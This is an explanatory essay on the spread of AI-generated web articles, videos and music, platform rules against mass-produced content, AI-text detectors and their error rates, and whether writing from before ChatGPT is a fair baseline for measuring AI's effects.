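The best-known estimate of how many web articles are AI-generated comes from the marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite ran 55,400 randomly selected English-language articles from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, through three AI detectors. For two detectors, it counted an article as primarily AI-generated if most of the text was classified as AI. For the third, it counted an article if the article as a whole was classified as AI or mixed. It then averaged the three results.

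By this measure, AI wrote 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and about 48% after two years. The share has stayed near half since early 2025 and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. In Graphite's tests, the detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite had generated with AI. When about half of all articles are AI-written, errors of that size in both directions nearly cancel out.

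Text that mixes AI and human writing is a bigger problem. Graphite didn't test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had rewritten. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, which reported the estimate in May 2026, cautions that people also use AI to outline and edit, which blurs the line between AI and human articles. The estimate also counts articles rather than readers. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic and that publishers stopped adding more because such articles did poorly in search, but it hasn't measured their traffic.

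Much of this material resembles what content farms used to publish. According to an article from Binghamton University, the AI-generated articles in Graphite's earlier study of over 65,000 articles were mostly news updates, how-to guides, lifestyle posts, reviews and product explainers.

### Video makers and paid writers

Creators use AI more for some steps than others. *Making AI-Enhanced Videos* (Anderson and Niu, 2025) analysed 274 YouTube tutorials on making videos with AI, published between September 2023 and February 2024. Most (61%) showed how to generate images or footage, 34% a synthetic voice and 31% a script. Only 15 (5.5%) used AI to find a topic, and six (2.2%) used it for titles. One tutorial used a tool that cut a long podcast into short clips, choosing the sections by a "virality score".

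These tutorials came from a search for videos about making AI content, so the percentages don't measure how many YouTubers use AI or how often. The categories also leave out thumbnails, although a tool that makes images for a video could just as easily make its thumbnail. The tutorials are also from an early period, and the method that Zou and Xu describe spread only after Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5.5 model in September 2026.

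Paid writers felt the change sooner. Writing search-optimised articles for company blogs had been steady, unglamorous work that helped many freelancers pay for other projects, according to Study Hall's *How AI Transformed The SEO Writing Gig* (2025). After ChatGPT, clients began to generate the drafts and sometimes paid a person to touch them up. More than half of about 300 respondents to a Freelancers Union survey said they had lost clients or opportunities because of AI. Freelancers who had noticed a loss may have been more likely to respond. But Study Hall also cites research on a large freelancing site, which found that listings for automatable writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to listings for less automatable work within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

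Study Hall describes a finance YouTuber who boasted in 2023 of replacing three part-time writers, who together cost him over $3,000 a month, with a 62-cent bill from OpenAI. The comparison leaves out his own time. If he spent even an hour a month writing prompts and reading the results, that hour was probably worth more than the bill.

### Does AI change how people speak?

People who write without AI may also be picking up its vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) first looked at 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", had become more common after its release. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise in about 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences. But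 academics often speak from notes, which a chatbot may have helped to write.

Yakura and colleagues therefore turned to podcasts and, in an updated version of the study, used software to pick out 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate. In sports podcasts, the share was slightly below the estimate.

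After its rise, use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below the estimate by the six months to April 2026. People had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it less, so either could explain the fall. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than expected.

The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to use only one of two synonyms, such as "mug" but never "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues note that people pick up words from human partners to a similar degree.

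Neither result shows whether AI changes the speech of people who never use it. The participants in the experiment had all just talked to a chatbot, and nobody knows which podcast speakers used one. A speaker might have learned "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article ChatGPT wrote or from another guest. The recordings are also all in English, and podcast hosts aren't typical speakers.

A smaller study found a more modest change. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Overall, twenty words linked to AI became moderately more common, while their synonyms barely changed. Fourteen of the twenty rose, but only five of the increases were statistically significant, and "delve" wasn't among them. "Crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. The researchers leave open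 whether AI caused the overall increase or the language was changing anyway.

### Writing for AI answers

Generative AI gives optimisers a new target as well as a new tool. Services such as ChatGPT can search the web, read several pages and write a single answer with a few links. Marketers use the terms answer engine optimisation (AEO) and generative engine optimisation (GEO) for attempts to appear in these answers.

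Much of SEO carries over, because a generative AI service still has to find a page before it can use it. A model then selects which passages to draw on. This step is new, and it gives writers a reason to make each passage understandable by itself, with the name, the figure and the direct answer close together. Even a good essay would be hard to use in this way if it wandered.

The reward changes too, because a person who gets a full answer from an AI may never visit the page, and a page without visitors earns no advertising money. A mattress company can still profit if the answer to a question about back pain names its mattress, but a site that depends on advertising gains little from being named. Answers can also differ from one user to the next, so writers have no fixed rank to look up, and their theories about what works will be at least as hard to check as Instagram influencers' theories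 about hashtags.

Graphite says a separate study it ran found that AI-generated articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. If so, mass-producing pages may be a poor way to get into AI answers. Graphite sells marketing services, and its chief executive teaches SEO and AEO, so it has an interest in the subject. Many AI articles may also be on new or obscure sites that would do badly even with human writers, which could explain the finding.

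### How platforms treat mass-produced material

YouTube has mostly responded through its pay rules. In July 2025 it renamed its policy on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that the policy covers mass-produced videos, which YouTube said had never been eligible for payment. The rules apply "regardless of how the content was made", according to PPC Land's *Google clarifies YouTube monetization policies amid creator confusion*. PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes* adds that using AI tools doesn't in itself cost a channel its income, though creators must disclose realistic material that they have altered or synthesised. Google's spam policy similarly covers pages that people or software produce in bulk to manipulate search rankings.

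In July 2026 YouTube named three kinds of video that can stop a channel from earning advertising money: low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」*, 2026). *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern, 2026) reports that YouTube says it was clarifying existing rules, not changing them. Only the third kind depends on AI. People wrote all of Demand Media's articles, but a similar policy would probably have caught some of them.

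A rule against sameness can also penalise people who work from a template. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify AI slop. Makers of "faceless" videos, who never appear on camera, complained that the crackdown hurt them too. No public figures show how many of them it affected.

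Other companies limit quantity directly. Zou and Xu note that in 2023 Amazon limited each account on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. Such a cap doesn't require the company to judge quality or detect AI, and it would inconvenience few human authors.

YouTube has begun to consider how music is made. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that in December 2026 YouTube was removing "fully AI" tracks from the payments it makes out of music subscriptions, because it wanted subscribers' money to go to the people who make the music. That is an argument about who deserves the money, so it would apply even to an AI song that listeners loved. Hutchinson expects disputes over where the line falls, for example when a person writes the lyrics and software does the rest.

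## Is human writing from before generative AI a poor baseline?

YouTube's decision to stop paying for fully AI-generated music assumes that people can separate human work from machine work. Anyone who compares an AI-written article with articles from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes a similar assumption, and the history of ranking algorithms gives some reason to doubt it. Software picked the subject of Demand Media's article on butterfly cake decorations, and YouTube's advertising rule gave creators a reason to stretch a nine-minute video to ten. The argument is that if machines already influenced what people made, older articles and videos aren't a purely human baseline, so it makes little sense to fault AI for falling short of them.

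A commenter called voytec made a blunt version of this argument on the discussion site Hacker News, under tomthe's post *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. Voytec argued that SEO had already polluted the web with one-sentence paragraphs and repeated keywords, written "for corporate bots, not other humans", and that generative AI is the second wave of this pollution.

But "purely human-made" can mean either that people composed the words or that no algorithm influenced what they chose to write, and either can be true without the other.

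| | People composed the words | Software composed the words |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking algorithm influenced them | A letter to a friend | A wedding speech from a chatbot |
| A ranking algorithm influenced them | A freelancer's article for eHow | An AI-written page aimed at Google |

The eHow article is purely human-made only in the first sense. The history of optimisation shows that a lot of older writing is not purely human-made in the second sense, which is a much weaker claim than saying that machines wrote it.

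*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) divides composition into prose and ideas, where the ideas are what the author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation. Either can come from a person or a model. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 documents covering all four combinations, one at a time, and it judged the source of the prose correctly 94% of the time and the source of the ideas 97% of the time. By their definition, the ideas in an eHow article were mostly the freelancer's, because the software supplied only the title.

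### Is AI slop a continuation of engagement farming?

Mark Carrigan, in *You can’t understand ‘AI slop’ without understanding engagement farming*, describes engagement farming as using whatever techniques win attention while keeping costs low. Social platforms rewarded this for years with money and status, and he sees AI slop as the result, made possible at scale by language models. He blames the economics of platforms more than AI-generated content itself, though he grants the two go together in practice.

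Even the definition of slop relies on a human baseline. In *Why Slop Matters* (2026), Kommers, Duede and colleagues describe slop as AI material that is typically superficially competent, takes much less effort than it would without AI, and is suited to mass production. The researcher Manoel Horta Ribeiro, whom Belshaw quotes in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, objects that the effort people expect keeps changing. Phone cameras, filters and automatic captions made videos easier to produce, yet few people call a video slop because its maker used an editing app. Judged by an earlier standard, he says, everything on TikTok would count as slop. He also points out that channels were mass-producing videos before generative AI, for instance by having a synthetic voice read a Reddit story over mobile game footage.

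Kommers and colleagues define slop without condemning it, and argue that it meets demand for material too specialised for anyone to be paid to make. Nicholas Spangler similarly conceded that Demand Media answered questions no newspaper editor would have assigned. Kommers and colleagues also compare slop with kitsch, the cheap popular art that the critic Clement Greenberg attacked in 1939. Greenberg's targets included Norman Rockwell, whose work now has a dedicated museum.

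People also complained about "slop" before generative AI. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) reports that people on anonymous forums used the word in the 2010s for films and other work they thought lazy and all alike.

Others hold that AI generation differs in kind from what came before. Robyn Speer, who created wordfreq, a dataset of word frequencies in many languages, accepts that the web always had spam, but in a note that Slashdot reported she called the earlier kind "manageable and often identifiable". Language models, she argues, produce text that seems to have an intention behind it when there is none. Deidre Popovich, a marketing professor whom Tom's Guide interviewed for *Clickbait evolved into AI slop*, compares making slop to playing a lottery, because each extra attempt costs almost nothing. In the same article, the software engineer Hryhorii Hoherchak calls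 slop "clickbait with a brain", since it can adjust to trends.

Li and Banks found more specific complaints in 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop. People objected to bodies that merged animal and human parts, misspelled signs, and plots in which characters suddenly became rich or changed location. A content farm filming real actors would rarely make these mistakes, but they are weak evidence of a lasting difference because they become rarer as the software improves.

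Though their conclusions differ, Carrigan accepts that AI greatly increased the scale of the problem, and Speer accepts that people produced junk before AI. Carrigan's view implies that a platform that banned AI but kept paying for engagement would go back to the human-made engagement farming of 2019. Speer's view implies that methods that caught the old spam will miss much of the new. Both predictions could come true, but how much either matters for the baseline depends on the baseline's purpose.

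### Telling AI text from human text

If optimisation had made human writing machine-like, AI text should be hard to recognise among company blog posts, which firms often publish to attract people from search engines. For *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) collected 2,250 such posts from 268 company websites, all saved before ChatGPT's release by the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A language model turned each post into a brief, and five models each wrote a post from every brief, giving 11,250 AI versions.

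Another model answered 203 fixed questions about every post. Madler's main result uses only the 176 questions about structure, such as whether the post stated its main point before the first section. He trained a classifier on posts from some of the companies and tested it on 290 human posts and 1,450 AI versions from companies left out of the training data. It scored 97.0 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on human and AI posts. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a classifier that called every post AI would be right 83.3% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 45.5.

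The typical AI post stated its thesis and plan, contrasted a modern approach with an outdated one, used a confident corporate tone and ended by restating its point. The human posts more often skipped these signposts, mentioned historical dates and had fewer than 800 words. Nine questions were enough to reach a score of 90.1.

Human posts were also much more varied. Madler measured how far each post's structure was from that of its 25 nearest neighbours. On average, human posts ranked at the 84th percentile for rarity and AI posts at the 44th. In 85.6% of the groups of one human post and its five AI versions, the human post was the most unusual, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The sample inflates this result somewhat, because it had five AI posts for every human one, which made AI posts more likely to have close neighbours. But human posts were also spread 1.41 times as widely as the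 average model's posts, and that measure doesn't depend on how crowded the sample is.

Some of the difference may come from the briefs, because a company's writer knew its products and customers, while the models had only a summary. The AI posts were also first drafts, without the editing a company might do before publishing. But when Madler had each model reword its own posts, which changed about 73% of their 13-word sequences, the score fell only to 96.1.

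The classifier scored 97.0, but 20 of its 29 mistakes on the test posts were human posts that it labelled AI, an imbalance that would matter in practice. It mislabelled about 7% of the human posts this way. The other nine mistakes were AI posts that it labelled human. Two detectors that looked at words instead of structure made no mistakes on the unedited posts, but two others made some, and one of those scored only 78.2.

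The human posts dated from 2008 to 2022 and Madler generated the AI versions in August 2026, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the period instead of the author. He checked whether structure could predict when a human post was published. The predictions scored 49.1, barely above the 47.3 from always guessing the larger group. Removing the features most closely linked to the year left the main score almost unchanged, at 96.7 to 97.0. These results are reassuring but limited, because one of the two groups had only 187 posts and three-quarters of the saved posts came from 2020 to 2022. They also don't show how people's posts changed after 2022. A fuller test would compare AI posts with human posts from the same year.

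Madler has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder and chief executive of Sitefire. According to Y Combinator's *sitefire* profile, the company turns the pages that AI services cite most into "AI-optimized, ready-to-publish web pages" for its customers. Madler discloses the interest and has published his code and questions, but the two people who checked the model's answers were also affiliated with the company. It isn't obvious which way the interest would bias the result, since a finding that AI posts look alike doesn't reflect well on a company that sells them.

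The study can't show whether optimised human writing is harder to distinguish from AI writing than other human writing is. Madler chose companies for which search was a "plausible acquisition channel", but he didn't show that anyone had optimised the posts. To find out, a researcher could sort old posts by how closely they followed SEO advice and see whether the classifier made more errors on those that followed it most closely.

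### How often detectors accuse old text

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly labels as AI. Text from before ChatGPT is useful for measuring this rate even if its writers were trying to rank on Google, because hardly any of them could have used a modern language model.

The best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English documents that Desai and colleagues tested, which included peer reviews, student essays, news and web pages. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of 200 texts from before 2022. Zero errors in 200 texts is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, and zero errors in 9,687 documents with a rate of up to about 0.03%.

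Whether human writing from before generative AI is a poor baseline depends on which detector verdicts count as accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on application essays written before ChatGPT. Both wrongly flagged few essays when only an "AI" label counted. Counting "mixed" labels too gave Pangram a far higher error rate but made little difference to GPTZero's. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted low-confidence verdicts.

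Older, freely available AI detectors can perform very badly. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. They tested each manuscript before and after a professional editor revised the English. Some of the results are below.

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged as AI | Flagged after human editing |
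|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same editing made one detector more likely to flag the manuscripts as AI-written and another less likely, although the author and the argument hadn't changed. These detectors were responding to style. Log-rank, for example, relies on how predictable each word is, and conventional academic English is fairly predictable. Jeong works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and the company has some interest in showing that detectors misjudge edited papers.

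Search writers have seen similar disagreements. Search Engine Journal described a July 2021 article that one tool rated 86% human and another rated 76% AI. This is only one article, but a detector based on predictability could plausibly misjudge formulaic prose written for search engines.

A pre-2022 baseline works for detection if the detector is good. Detection is about who composed a text, so a ranking algorithm's influence on these texts doesn't change their correct label.

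### Collecting a clean sample of human language

Linguists and companies that train language models want large samples of what people write. Software had already written some of the text on the pre-2022 web, which is a more serious defect for their purposes than SEO.

One method was article spinning, in which a publisher used software to replace words in an article with synonyms so that search engines wouldn't recognise the copies as duplicates. A template with ten places that each offer three options, such as "quick", "fast" and "speedy", yields $3^{10}$ = 59,049 versions. People wrote the template, but software assembled the versions, and people may not have read most of them. The results were often clumsy, since a synonym that fits one sentence may be wrong in another.

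Publishers also machine-translated pages to reach searches in other languages. Madler cites research by Thompson and colleagues, which found that machine translation accounts for a large share of the pages that exist in several languages, especially low-quality SEO material. Desai and colleagues met the same problem in their test data. Of the 11,689 documents labelled fully human in their datasets, they left 2,002 out of the false-positive test because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of the non-English ones. They also excluded machine-translated spam. Pangram's perfect result on old text therefore comes from data that had been cleaned.

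Human SEO writing distorts the sample in a different way. Sean Bromilow switched from "savoury" to "savory" because of what people type into Google, but anyone counting words on Canadian websites would take the change as evidence of how Canadians spell. The count would still accurately record what people published.

Speer stopped updating wordfreq partly because she thought generative AI had made the problem unmanageable. Web pages were an important source for the project, and she doubted that anyone had "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". Her note, which a mailing list reposted as *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, also gives reasons unrelated to data quality. She disliked how much language research had come to depend on OpenAI and Google, and didn't want to be associated with the mass collection of text for training AI. Her decision is therefore better evidence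 of how an experienced compiler of word counts saw the situation than of how much the counts had changed.

Writing from before generative AI can be a much better baseline than newer text, even though Voytec is right that the older web was never clean. Researchers can remove spun articles, or avoid the web altogether by using letters, books and recorded conversation. The date of an old text also rules out ChatGPT as its source, and cleaning new text can't provide that assurance.

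### Measuring what AI changed

The choice of baseline matters most when someone wants to say how much AI changed online content. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers score articles for sensationalism from 0 to 100. The average was 20 in 2005, before most publishers followed their clicks closely, 50 in 2021, and 65 in 2026, when many publishers use AI. The increase by 2026 is 45 points measured from 2005 but 15 points measured from 2021, and real comparisons can differ in the same way.

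| Baseline | Score without AI | "AI effect" in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles from 2005 | 20 | 45 |
| Articles from 2021 | 50 | 15 |
| The trend from 2005 to 2021, continued to 2026 | 59.4 | 5.6 |

The score rose by 30 points in 16 years, or 1.875 a year. Five more years at that rate would have taken it to 59.4 without any AI, which leaves about 6 points that the earlier trend doesn't explain. The 45-point figure measures the total change since 2005, most of which happened before ChatGPT existed. Attributing all of it to AI would include changes publishers were already making.

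The third figure isn't necessarily right. If the score had reached 46 by 2016 and then risen slowly to 50, the recent trend would be only 0.8 points a year. Continuing that trend gives 54 in 2026 and leaves 11 points, almost twice as many. The two calculations differ only in what they assume would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

Comparing AI users with writers who avoid AI in 2026 would not solve the problem either. Writers who avoid it may differ in other ways, and they may have started to imitate the AI articles they compete with. Some people may even use words in speech, such as "delve", that they picked up from chatbots.

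In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) adapted a method for estimating pandemic deaths, which compares the actual number of deaths with the number expected in normal times. They used 14.4 million biomedical abstracts (the summaries at the start of papers) from 2010 to mid-2024. For each word, they drew a line through its frequencies in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. The gap between the actual and expected frequency was the word's excess.

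"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its rise looks small as a ratio, but the share of abstracts containing it was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. If the extra uses came from language models, at least 4.5% of abstracts were written or edited with one. The true share must be higher, since a model can edit an abstract without adding "potential". Combining ten common words raised the minimum to 11.0%, and a separate set of 222 rare words gave 11.1%. Faitel, in *More Human Than Human*, gives 13.5% for the same year without naming a study.

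Vocabulary changes for other reasons too, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for earlier years. They found 189 excess words in 2021, during the Covid pandemic, and 382 in the first half of 2024. The pandemic words were nearly all about the subject, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The 2024 words were nearly all matters of style, such as "intricate", which a new disease doesn't explain.

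The abstracts from 2021 and 2022 weren't purely human in the second sense either, because authors wrote them to please journals and reviewers, and probably to turn up in database searches. This doesn't undermine the method, which only needs a steady baseline.

In a follow-up by the same group, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to raise the minimum. Let $p$ be the share of abstracts that would contain a word without AI, $q$ the share that do contain it, and $\beta$ the share that went through a language model. Suppose the model always adds the word. Then $q = (1-\beta)p + \beta$, which gives

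$$\beta = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

A real model adds the word only some of the time, so it would have to edit more abstracts to produce the same rise. The formula therefore gives a minimum. By December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%. Dividing that 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word gives a minimum AI-edited share of about 25%. With large sets of words, almost every AI-edited paper contains at least one, so the minimum comes close to the true share. On that basis, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of full papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025.

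Their results by country show how much the baseline matters. By 2025 the marker words were about equally common in papers from mainly English-speaking countries and in papers from elsewhere. But before ChatGPT they had been much rarer in the second group, so the estimated share of AI-assisted papers in 2025 is higher there, at 72% compared with 37%. A single worldwide baseline would have hidden this difference.

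Holzwarth and colleagues warn that their extrapolation becomes "more tenuous" with each year after 2022, because people may copy the style of language models or deliberately avoid it. They think both effects are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. Their estimates broadly match surveys of scientists.

The method would be harder to apply to online content that depends on ranking. Scientific style normally changes slowly, so a straight line is a reasonable forecast. But a platform can change its ranking rule overnight, and creators may change their work within months. If Facebook had changed its feed in early 2023, researchers extrapolating from 2022 would have mistaken the results for effects of AI. They would need to know when the rules changed, or compare platforms that changed them at different times.

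Detector scores need a baseline too. Wu and colleagues' detector scored LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT well above zero, so an average of about 0.5 in recent posts doesn't mean AI wrote half of them.

### Judging whether writing is any good

The argument against the human baseline is strongest for quality, because knowing that a person wrote an article is very little help in judging whether it is worth reading. Spangler spent about twenty minutes on his piece about lawnmower recalls. An AI article will seem more impressive next to that piece than next to one a reporter spent a month on.

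A fairer comparison matches the genre and the incentive. A researcher could compare AI-written and human-written headphone reviews that both earn commission, or a chatbot's recipe with a food blogger's. Madler's study did part of this by having the models write to the same brief as the company's own post, though he compared structure, not quality. Matching helps show what AI adds to a particular trade, but it sets a low standard where the trade was already bad. If two headphone reviews are equally useless to readers, the comparison will find no difference between them.

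Comparing articles one by one also ignores quantity. Even if AI reviews are as good as the human ones they replace, publishers might produce ten times as many, which would make the few good reviews harder to find.

The alternative is to judge the article directly. Accuracy is the most useful test, because a reader or editor can check it without knowing who wrote the piece. But checking is expensive, and the freelancers and publishers who skimped on it did so to save money. Accuracy also isn't enough, since every sentence of the Rover.com page on cats and blueberries could have been correct without answering the question. Li and Banks describe a taxonomy by Shaib and colleagues that covers how useful and reliable a text's information is and how well it is written. Shaib and colleagues found that people's judgements of slop don't divide neatly into yes and no, and their criteria would apply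 just as well to a human article.

Effort is a worse test. Readers can't see it, and Horta Ribeiro's objection applies, since every new tool reduces the work a given result requires. A careful person might use AI to draft an article in ten minutes and then spend three hours checking it, which would be more work than Spangler did. Effort is more useful as evidence about motive, because someone who hasn't read their own article is unlikely to care whether it helps anyone.

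Disclosing AI use lets readers decide for themselves whether authorship matters. But a "written with AI" label covers only who wrote the text. Readers wouldn't learn from it that a human reviewer chose the headphones because of the commission, or that an editor chose the subject from search data. Those facts are at least as relevant if the concern is that something other than the reader's interest shaped the article.

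Google's spam policy largely avoids using human writing as a baseline. Mass-produced pages count as what Google calls scaled content abuse if their main purpose is to manipulate search rankings, whether "automation, humans or a combination are involved", as Madler quotes the rule. A content farm with 10,000 freelancers could therefore break the rule, and using AI to write a useful page does not necessarily break it.

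The rule is hard to apply because it depends on purpose, which outsiders can't observe and which is often mixed. Demand Media chose the title "Where can I donate a car in Dallas?" for its advertising value, but someone in Dallas with an old car may have found the article useful. Google has to infer purpose from signs such as volume, repetition and lack of original material, and a publisher who loses traffic can't easily check its reasoning. Facebook takes a simpler approach. According to Li and Banks, Facebook vice-president Jagjit Chawla has said that the company treats slop the same as human-made content and lets people's reactions decide what spreads. Like Google's rule, this avoids asking who made a post, but it treats engagement as a measure of quality, which was the mistake YouTube tried to correct in 2012.

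Sometimes readers want writing partly because a person wrote it. A university reads an application essay partly to learn how the applicant thinks, and a friend values a condolence letter because somebody sat down to write it. A chatbot's substitute would fail in both cases, even if it were accurate and well written. These readers care about human-made writing in the first sense, which decades of SEO don't affect.
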